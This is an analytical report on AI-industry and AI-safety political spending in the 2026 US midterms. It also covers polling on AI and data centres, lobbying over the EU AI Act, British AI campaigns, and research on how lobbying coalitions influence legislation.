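Two networks of political committees, one seeking stricter AI rules and the other lighter ones, spent more than $110 million on the 2026 congressional elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). In November the Democrats won both houses, and over half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But the networks spent most of their money in primaries, often on candidates who were likely to win anyway, and voters were angrier about data centres than about frontier models.

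### Who paid for the campaigns

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and supports candidates who want one federal framework to override stricter state laws. It funds Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans (*Leading the Future*, from the campaign-finance tracker Citation Needed). By the end of March 2026, the main committee had reported $75.5 million in receipts to the Federal Election Commission. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each (Transformer, *Leading the Future*, 2026). The four gave more than 99 per cent of the total.

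The Brockmans gave as individuals. By that summer OpenAI was praising state frontier AI laws, while money from its president, Greg Brockman, was helping candidates who wanted Congress to override them.

The network claimed to have raised more than $125 million in 2025, but its main committee's report, Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026), shows $50.3 million. By April it was claiming more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference between the claims and the filing may be pledges, and some may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that does not have to name its donors. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, has also alleged that Think Big and American Mission use shell companies to hide whom they pay, in a complaint described in its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency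 Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026).

Brad Carson, who also leads ARI, and the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart run the rival network, Public First. Its parent organisation, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) attributes half of this to Anthropic, but the company has disclosed only $20 million. Anthropic employees gave another $3.2 million directly to the network's super PACs, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Dario Amodei gave $1 million, and Jan Leike, who had signed the 2024 employees' letter supporting SB 1047, gave $400,000.

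Public First Action is a non-profit too, so the public does not know where most of its other money came from, even though the group wants AI companies to disclose more. Its spending is also hard to trace. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the elections, but its Democratic and Republican committees reported only about $26 million in independent expenditures, meaning spending that supports or opposes candidates but is not controlled by them. The rest may include issue advertising, overheads and transfers to other committees.

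Meta concentrated on state politics, where legislators had written SB 53 and the laws modelled on it. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (2026) cites a report that the company put $65 million into super PACs for state candidates. The unsigned tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) reported that the two largest committees, which held all of that money, were dormant by June. It recorded $1.9 million of spending by Meta's committees, which were active in Texas and Illinois. Federal filings are a poor guide to state races, so the final total may be higher.

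### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two networks fought most directly over Alex Bores, co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who was running in the 23 June Democratic primary for the Manhattan seat Representative Jerry Nadler was giving up. Think Big spent $8.16 million against him (Transformer, *Think Big*, 2026), and Public First's Democratic committee spent $15.03 million supporting him (Transformer, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, 2026). The race was the second most expensive House primary on record, according to AdImpact figures in the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

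Think Big's best-known advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software US immigration agents use. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, had co-founded Palantir. The attack suited Democratic primary voters, who could dislike immigration raids whatever they thought about AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that AI committees in Texas ran advertisements that never mentioned AI.

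Bores's allies did talk about AI money. The Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC, spent $250,000 on two videos about how badly AI billionaires wanted to stop him, Whitney Curry Wimbish reported in the *American Prospect*.

Micah Lasher beat Bores by 39.1 per cent to 35.0 per cent, according to the Associated Press count in Ainauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. The $8 million spent attacking Bores may have been decisive, but either of two other factors could also explain the four-point gap. Nadler had picked Lasher as his successor, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

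Leading the Future defeated Bores, but Lasher supported the same policy and had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out. The campaign may still have deterred other legislators from writing AI bills by showing that doing so could draw $8 million in attacks, although Bores also drew nearly twice as much in support. Adam Kovacevich, who heads Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that Public First's side had wanted to be able to say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion", which Bores's defeat prevented.

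The victory hurt Leading the Future. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against the industry's super PACs. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million but withdrew after OpenAI employees objected. In October the investor Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

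### Why a high win rate proves little

| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Anthropic and its employees |
| Money the network said it had raised | More than $140 million by April 2026 | More than $80 million by June 2026 |
| Reported spending for or against candidates | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Largest race | $8.2 million against Bores | $15 million for Bores |
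| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

The last row shows a higher success rate for Leading the Future, at 85 per cent against 59 per cent, but a committee can raise its rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. If a committee gave $1,000 to every House member whose party won the district by 30 points last time, nearly all of them would win, even if the money didn't change a single result. A fair measure of influence would compare each result with what would have happened without the money, which nobody can observe.

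Leading the Future often backed favourites. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that in May the group announced support for Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, both frontrunners endorsed by President Trump. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) reports that Public First's Republican committee also spent $808,000 on Hern, so each network could claim him as its own.

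Leading the Future's record was worse where the outcome was in doubt. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that two of its committees spent $4.8 million in the final weeks on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that two Republicans whom American Mission had supported with more than $500,000, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, also lost. Public First's win rate also overstates its success, because Bores counts as one loss among 17 although he received more than half of the money its two candidate committees reported spending.

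Leading the Future's early spending may have made a difference in some districts, because a primary can matter more than the general election in a safe seat, and advertising may help most when voters do not know the candidates. But both networks did little in the contests that decided control of Congress. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future did not stay out for lack of money, since it had $31.5 million in hand at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The Intercept concluded that it had held back because the public had turned against data centres and AI.

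Donors may care less about who wins than about how the winner votes, but it was uncertain whether their spending influenced that either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Public First had also run advertisements for him, praising his apparent opposition to federal preemption, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after he won.

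Two winners may matter more to the safety organisations than the totals. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House, and so did Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Public First supported both and gave $3 million to a committee backing Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Both might have won without its support, but Congress will have two members who have already negotiated AI laws with the industry.

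### Unions and progressive groups

At the AFL-CIO's convention in June, union leaders directed their message about AI at politicians who might run for president in 2028, though none had been invited, Axios reported. "You're either with workers or you're with millionaires," said the federation's president, Liz Shuler. Chrissy Lynch of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO criticised an executive order on AI from Governor Newsom, a likely candidate, because it commissioned more research when unions wanted action. Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses" bill three months later, though he had other reasons to do so.

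Unions took a more direct part in the midterms through the Guardrails Alliance. It launched in June with $5 million from technology workers, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026), and AI safety researchers also backed it. The alliance thus brought much of the coalition behind SB 1047 into one campaign organisation, though with far less money than either of the larger networks.

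The Alliance spent more than $1 million each against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and Flint, a Republican in Montana. Both lost. Gomez's defeat is better evidence of the Alliance's influence, because it also spent $300,000 supporting the challenger who beat him, while Flint was running in a very good year for Democrats.

On 7 October, Guardrails Action and other progressive groups published their demands in a letter. Politicians who did not commit to AI safety regulation would face "active, mobilized opposition" (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The letter came less than a month before the election, when the primaries were largely over. Progressive groups rarely gain by helping a Republican beat a Democrat in November, so Democrats had more reason to worry about their next primary than about this election.

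### How the question changes the answer

In 2024 the sponsors of SB 1047 claimed that 77 per cent of California voters supported it. CalChamber published a poll in which 28 per cent supported it and 46 per cent opposed it.

CalChamber told poll respondents that the bill would create a new state agency, that small start-ups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, instead described a bill that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Support in its polls that summer ranged from 59 to 70 per cent.

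Both descriptions were one-sided. CalChamber left out the danger the bill was meant to reduce, and the institute left out the cost. Most respondents presumably knew little about SB 1047 beyond the description in the question, so these polls are better evidence of how people reacted to each side's arguments than of what Californians thought about the bill.

Gallup's 2025 question was more useful because it included a trade-off. Gallup found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. That is strong support for regulation in general, but someone could want such rules and still dislike outside audits or SB 1047's liability clause.

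The AFL-CIO's polling in May 2026 found wide support for limits on AI at work. *New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO Says* (Ryan, 2026) reports that workers also trusted unions more than either political party to push for AI policies that protect them. The federation had an interest in that answer, and a question about protecting workers naturally favours unions and does not measure whom voters would trust on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

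### What mattered to voters in November

In NBC's exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. These are high figures for a subject that hardly featured in earlier elections, but the question about voting combined AI with data centres, so its results don't distinguish voters who fear rogue models from those who fear higher electricity bills.

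A voter can also call several issues "major" at once. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher among voters' concerns. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that a Marquette poll in Wisconsin before the election found strong opposition to data centres, but respondents ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

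The best evidence about people's reasons is an August survey of 1,000 adults, which its researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Sixty-five per cent opposed a data centre in their community, as did 52 per cent of Republicans. When the researchers asked why, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Only 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry.

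A frontier safety law would do nothing about noise, water or electricity bills. The backlash against data centres also puts pressure on the coalition, because construction unions have an interest in them. AI safety organisations can benefit from public distrust of AI companies, but they cannot assume that people who voted against a data centre want model audits.

### Did AI give Democrats their majorities?

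Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Opposition to data centres probably won them some votes. In the August survey, people who opposed data centres preferred Democratic House candidates by 48 per cent to 25, and opposition was still associated with Democratic support after the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographics. But some voters may have turned against data centres because Trump promoted them, in which case their politics explains their opposition rather than the reverse. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area, yet most still voted Republican.

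The local ballot measures are clearer evidence of public opinion, because voters were deciding about data centres rather than a party. They approved 40 of the 41 measures, according to the same researchers.

The AI super PACs contributed very little to the majorities. Public First backed ten winners, at least one of them a Republican. Even if all ten had been Democrats who owed it their seats, the party would still have had 31 more House members than it needed for a majority without those seats. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, about four times as much as the two AI networks together, and the Republicans still lost.

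The results may matter more for how members of Congress judge the risks of regulating AI. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of pro-AI spending. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, replied in effect that fear would not be enough, since AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A network that failed to win close elections could still help hold together the 41 senators needed to block a bill.

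Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, and that more than two dozen have joined. However, some incoming Democratic committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

The election may have changed more in the states. Democrats gained six governorships and took full control of six more state governments. Safety organisations can therefore seek frontier AI laws in more states that resemble the three that already have them, though Democratic control does not guarantee success, since California's Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047.

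## Do the same groups line up the same way in Europe and the United Kingdom?

The European Union debated rules for AI developers in late 2023, a few months before Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047. Much as in California, AI safety organisations, well-known researchers and performers' unions wanted such rules and most industry associations did not. But in Europe, an association of small businesses also sided with the safety organisations, as did human-rights groups of the kind that mostly stayed neutral on SB 53. In Britain, unions, creators and safety campaigners have each asked for a different law.

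### What 505 organisations told the European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, consulted the public from February to June 2020 on the white paper that led to the EU's AI Act. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) uses the responses to compare what different kinds of organisation wanted. It covers 505 of the 1,216 responses, leaving out 460 that did not identify the respondent, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU.

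Respondents rated each item from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Six items covered dangers, such as discrimination, threats to safety and decisions that nobody can explain, and six covered mandatory requirements, including record-keeping, human oversight and clear liability rules. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set to give every organisation one score for concern and another for how strict it wanted the law to be. They then estimated the typical scores for each type of organisation.

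| Type of organisation | Responses | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than everyone else and wanted looser rules, but the gap in support for strict rules was only about half a point. They still rated mandatory requirements as important. Technology companies wanted rules about as strict as other businesses did. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, where businesses favoured looser rules.

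These scores probably exaggerate the agreement, because respondents could call a requirement important without saying what they would give up for it. They differed more when they wrote in their own words. The European arm of CCIA, which later opposed SB 1047, warned that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation". A union body wanted to ban software from making decisions about workers if it could not explain them.

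The study groups unions with public authorities, so it can't show how far unions agreed with other groups. The consultation took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and its questions did not cover biological weapons or loss of control. The results therefore describe attitudes to AI regulation in general, not to rules for frontier AI.

### The dispute over general-purpose models

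The Commission's 2021 proposal mostly regulated AI according to its use, with the strictest duties for high-risk uses such as hiring. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. The Council, which represents national governments, also had to agree. Spain, then its chair, proposed transparency rules for all foundation models and further duties for "very capable" ones, according to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023).

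On 9 November France, Germany and Italy objected to any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Nine days later the three governments circulated a joint paper arguing that the risks lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology. They wanted developers to follow a code of conduct and publish technical information about their models, with sanctions only after repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. CCIA and its allies made much the same argument for regulating uses when they asked Newsom to veto SB 1047.

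France and Germany each had a young company to protect. Mistral, a Paris developer founded that April, had hired as its main lobbyist Cédric O, President Emmanuel Macron's former digital minister, who had called for more regulation while in office. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Aleph Alpha's lobbying papers asked the government to regulate applications but not models, and Germany adopted that position.

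Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two companies "tipped the scales". Its evidence shows that the companies had unusual access and that ministers repeated their arguments, but France and Germany might have wanted to protect their AI industries anyway. The founder of Dust, another French start-up, gave the most direct testimony of influence, writing after a dinner with Macron that he had said something one week and seen the state announce a policy based on it the next.

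In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which was investing €15 million in it. The companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied for looser rules, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The timing does not prove that it had, but the deal undermined the argument that lighter rules would make Europe independent of American technology companies.

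### Why some small businesses wanted developer rules

The German and French industry associations BDI and MEDEF opposed Spain's proposal, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Thirty-three digital industry associations asked negotiators to limit the requirements for foundation models to transparency. In DigitalEurope's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), they cited data suggesting that a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put a single AI product on the market under the Act. The company selling the product would bear that cost, so exempting the developer of the underlying model would not obviously reduce it.

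The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 businesses, wanted the EU AI Act to cover foundation models, according to AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023). Under the draft Act, a small company that built hiring software on GPT-4 would already be responsible for a high-risk product. If the Act exempted GPT-4 itself, the company would have to answer for flaws in the model that it could not fix. The Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, cited the alliance in support of this argument in *Protect the EU AI Act*.

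SB 1047 put no comparable duties on businesses that used AI, so Californian start-ups had no burden to share with developers. They were more worried about losing access to open models. This helps explain why safety organisations found allies among small businesses in Brussels, while start-up founders opposed them in Sacramento.

### Researchers, rights groups and creators

Yoshua Bengio said that exempting foundation models went "completely against the European values of protecting the public", according to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on these models. It also lists the Future of Life Institute and the AI Now Institute, which concentrates on corporate power and present harms, among the supporters of binding requirements. On 26 November the ethics initiative AI4People appealed to the leaders of France, Germany and Italy, arguing in a letter that companies regulating themselves might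 put profits before public safety (Davies, *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, 2023). Two days later AI experts told the German government that dropping foundation models would be a "historic failure" (Verfassungsblog, *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, 2023).

Human-rights groups supported these demands but had other priorities. In Amnesty International's *EU* (2023), its secretary general, Agnès Callamard, urged the three governments not to give in to the industry over foundation models. But her examples were systems that assess welfare claims, monitor public spaces and predict crime. Amnesty belonged to a coalition led by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups. EDRi's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023) is an appeal from 16 organisations about AI in policing, migration control and national security. Because the AI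 Act covered both developers and uses, these groups could defend the rules for developers without leaving the bill they were already working on. But negotiators could also trade the rules for developers against the rules on uses.

Creators had a direct interest in the rules for models. Thirteen organisations, including international federations of actors', musicians' and journalists' unions, wanted developers to keep and disclose records of the copyrighted works they used in training. They were "deeply alarmed" by the proposed self-regulation, according to the European Writers' Council's *For an innovation and creator friendly AI Act* (2023). SAG-AFTRA, by contrast, supported SB 1047 although the bill did not address copyright or digital replicas.

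The creators also lobbied their national governments. Seventy French organisations had written to their prime minister in October, according to CEPIC's *Let's build a world-class AI that respects literary and artistic property rights* (2023). The following January, while EU governments were considering the final text, 44 German associations and their allies wrote to Chancellor Olaf Scholz and his ministers, according to the Copyright Initiative's *AI Act* (2024).

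Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. Corporate Europe Observatory called it a major victory for the largest technology companies, because it removed most of Parliament's proposed duties, including checks on fundamental rights. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the deal "perfectly manageable".

But France, Germany and Italy did not get the self-regulation they had asked for. All developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, which gave creators part of what they wanted. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. They can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As written, both the duties and the fines are stricter than SB 53's.

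### The code of practice and the 2026 delays

The Act left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. France, Germany and Italy had wanted a code instead of binding rules, but this one supplements them. Independent experts drafted it, and Bengio was one of the chairs. In early 2025 Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Corporate Europe Observatory and its German ally LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

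When the final code appeared in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral agreed to sign it. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Creators had asked the Commission for "meaningful implementation" of the Act in October 2024 (Euronews, 2024), and many of their organisations later said that the code did not protect their rights.

The next dispute was about the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI. These were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November the Commission proposed a delay in its Digital Omnibus package, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. NetChoice made a similar argument against Illinois's audits. EDRi and more than 100 other civil-society organisations and trade unions signed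 a joint letter opposing the weakening of digital protections, but did not stop the delay.

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses such as hiring, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay therefore affected the rules that mattered most to unions and rights groups, while the duties for developers of general-purpose models had already begun to apply in August 2025. The package was meant to reduce the burden on business, but it also advanced child protection by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

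### Three campaigns in Britain

In April 2024 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the main federation of British unions, published a draft law, the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, which Parliament has not passed. Employers would have to assess the risks and consult workers before using AI for important decisions such as hiring or dismissal. Workers could ask for an explanation and for a human to reconsider the decision. The bill is similar to the AFL-CIO's principles and California's SB 7, and like them it does not cover frontier models.

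Musicians and authors fought over copyright instead. In December 2024 the UK government proposed to let AI companies train on published works unless the owners opted out. More than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, responded with an album of recordings of empty studios. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment to make AI companies disclose which works they had used. More than 400 people, including Paul McCartney and Elton John, backed it.

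The Lords voted several times for versions of Kidron's proposal, but the elected House of Commons rejected them. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025 without the disclosure rule, though it required ministers to report on copyright and AI. Kidron has also campaigned for children's safety online, but this campaign concerned creators' work rather than catastrophic risk.

The safety campaign has concentrated on individual legislators. By December 2025 ControlAI, a group whose backers include Jaan Tallinn, had persuaded more than 100 members of both houses of Parliament to support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. They came from several parties and included the former defence secretary Des Browne. Their support is evidence of interest within Parliament, but not of an alliance with unions or creators. During the European dispute, ControlAI had also published a YouGov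 poll in which more than two-thirds of respondents in four countries supported regulating foundation models, Davies reports.

Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* (September 2026) listed no frontier AI bill. A Californian senator can introduce such a bill and expect a committee hearing, but in Britain the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, so a member's own bill rarely becomes law without ministers' support. ControlAI could therefore gather 100 supporters in Parliament without there being a bill for them to vote on.

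### Why the alliances differ from those in the United States

European unions have more formal ways to influence policy. The Commission must consult unions and employers before it proposes laws on social policy. This requirement did not apply to the AI Act, which the Commission based mainly on its powers over the single market. An official committee that includes union representatives still gave an opinion on the act. In Germany, elected works councils can negotiate over technology that monitors employees. The AFL-CIO is asking American employers to accept this kind of negotiation, among other things. British unions have no comparable general right, which may be why the TUC put consultation in its bill.

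European workers also had some protection before the AI Act. Since 2018, EU data-protection law has restricted fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. A 2024 directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss people who work through apps. California's SB 947 leaves out many of these workers because it excludes independent contractors. Britain kept the data-protection rule after leaving the EU but relaxed it in the same 2025 Act that the musicians opposed. Where workers already have such rights, unions have less need to trade support with AI safety organisations to win them.

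Campaign money matters less too. In a general election, a British party may spend about £54,000 for each constituency it contests, and the law also limits outside campaigners, so nobody could legally match the $8.16 million that Think Big spent against Alex Bores. But companies can still gain influence by lobbying. Verfassungsblog cites an estimate that technology companies spent more than €97 million a year lobbying EU institutions, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that 78 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. Even Mistral, with only 22 employees, had a lobbyist who had served in Macron's government.

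## Do broad coalitions change laws?

Between April and September 2025, the number of groups registered in support of SB 53 more than tripled. The governor signed the bill, so the growing coalition may have succeeded, but cuts made after July suggest that the bill became weaker as more groups joined.

### Why influence is hard to show

A bill with a good chance of passing attracts groups that want to share in the success, so a long list of supporters may be a result of the bill's good chances rather than the cause. Concessions can also lengthen the list. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only after the last cuts to the bill, so its endorsement may partly reflect what the sponsors had given up.

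Much of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the answer, such as sponsors, who recruit supporters and publicise the total. Bargaining over a clause usually takes place in calls and private drafts. A legislator may also leave a clause out of the first draft because she expects an industry to attack it, in which case the public record contains no trace of the industry's influence.

Researchers commonly measure a group's influence by checking whether it got the outcome it wanted, asking it how influential it was, or asking others in the field. *Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) compared these three methods using a survey of 312 participants in Swiss energy policy. SEIU California and Encode would score equally on outcomes for SB 53 because both wanted Newsom to sign it, although Encode worked on the bill for months and SEIU may only have sent a letter. Asking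 groups about themselves encourages them to exaggerate, and asking others probably favours famous organisations.

### What would studies of lobbying predict?

The largest study of American lobbying, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), gives little support to the idea that bigger coalitions win. To avoid studying only famous fights, the researchers drew organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active a greater chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each which issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to payments for clinical social workers. The researchers followed each issue for about four years and grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side", whether or not they worked together.

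After four years, policy had not changed on 58 of the 98 issues, had changed modestly on 13 and had changed significantly on 27. Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no relation between the number of advocates on a side and its success. The correlation was 0.10, which could easily have arisen by chance. Even if it were real, it would account for about 1 per cent of the variation in success.

Spending was a little better at most as a predictor of success. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52 per cent of the issues where the researchers could compare spending. One reason is that rich groups often have poor allies and rich opponents. If Anthropic and a small youth group both support a bill, they win or lose together, so the result cannot show that wealth helps.

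Support from the executive branch mattered much more. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that an otherwise typical attempt to change policy had a 24 per cent chance of producing a change within two years if the president's administration was not defending the existing policy, and 6 per cent if it was. Unions lost on nine of the eleven issues where they faced business. Coalitions of citizen groups with unions or professional associations did better, winning seven of sixteen. These numbers are small and the issues differed, so they are only weak evidence that unions benefit from having allies.

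Applied to AI, these results suggest that the last dozen names on SB 53's list of supporters mattered far less than Newsom's attitude, and that attempts to override state AI laws would usually fail. Both fit what happened. But President Trump supported preemption from November 2025 and still had no statute a year later, a poor result for an executive by this study's standards. SB 53 also looks like a modest change, which was the rarest outcome in the sample. The comparison is rough because a bill faces fewer obstacles in California, where one party controls the legislature and the governorship, than in Congress.

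Other research suggests that the most powerful lobbies have more influence. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) describes a finding by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page that the positions of leading interest groups and industries predicted policy much better than public opinion did. Both findings could be right if powerful groups usually prevail when they agree and cancel each other out when they don't. Baumgartner and colleagues found organisations from *Fortune* magazine's list of the most powerful lobbies on opposite sides of 17 issues. If so, the division among AI developers over SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 helped those bills more than any number of additional non-profits could have.

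*Lobbying in the European Union* (Klüver, 2013) compared what 2,696 interest groups told the European Commission on 56 policy issues with the resulting legislation. It concluded that EU institutions give interest groups influence in exchange for information, citizens' support and economic power, and that what a coalition can supply in total matters more than what any one member has. AI safety organisations can offer information, and unions and parents' groups can claim to speak for many citizens, but only companies have much economic power. Companies holding most of that power opposed SB 1047, while OpenAI and Anthropic backed SB 315. If Klüver is right, their backing could make up for the apparent absence of unions.

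Variety within a coalition seems to help only on some issues. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) examined 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. On issues that mobilised many advocates, coalitions that combined different kinds of interest, such as business associations and charities, had significantly more success than uniform ones. On issues that mobilised few, the more varied coalitions tended to do worse. Junk's explanation is that politicians on contested issues worry about the repercussions of decisions that lack broad support. They worry less when few advocates are involved, but a varied coalition still has to keep dissimilar members working together.

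The defeat of the ban on state AI laws fits Junk's finding, since the issue was contested and the ban's opponents were extremely varied. SB 1047 does not fit, because it was just as contested and Newsom vetoed it despite its varied supporters. But one exception does not disprove a finding about averages, and many of SB 1047's most unusual allies backed it only after the legislature had voted.

Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) makes a related argument that organisations speaking for poor people in American social policy, which have little money for lobbying, can gain influence by working with unlikely partners. If the same is true of AI, a Republican attorney general would add far more to a letter than a tenth AI safety organisation would.

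Varied coalitions may have more effect after a law passes, when officials write the detailed rules. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) analysed joint comments from organisations on nearly 350 rules that US federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that contained different kinds of organisation, but did not favour those of bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. New York's new AI office will write rules under the RAISE Act, which could test whether this result carries over. If it does, a joint comment from a union, a children's charity and a safety organisation should do better there than one from three safety organisations.

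None of these researchers could assign coalitions to proposals at random. A varied coalition may form because a proposal already has wide appeal, so the findings may overstate how much a sponsor gains by recruiting another unlikely partner. Four years may also be too short to judge who won. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, revisits the 98 issues to examine whether the original winners are still winning.

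### Research on AI companies' influence

Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing policy through agenda-setting, 13 through direct advocacy and 10 through influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. The interviews show how specialists think companies influence policy, which can help researchers decide what to investigate, but they are weak evidence that a company changed any particular law.

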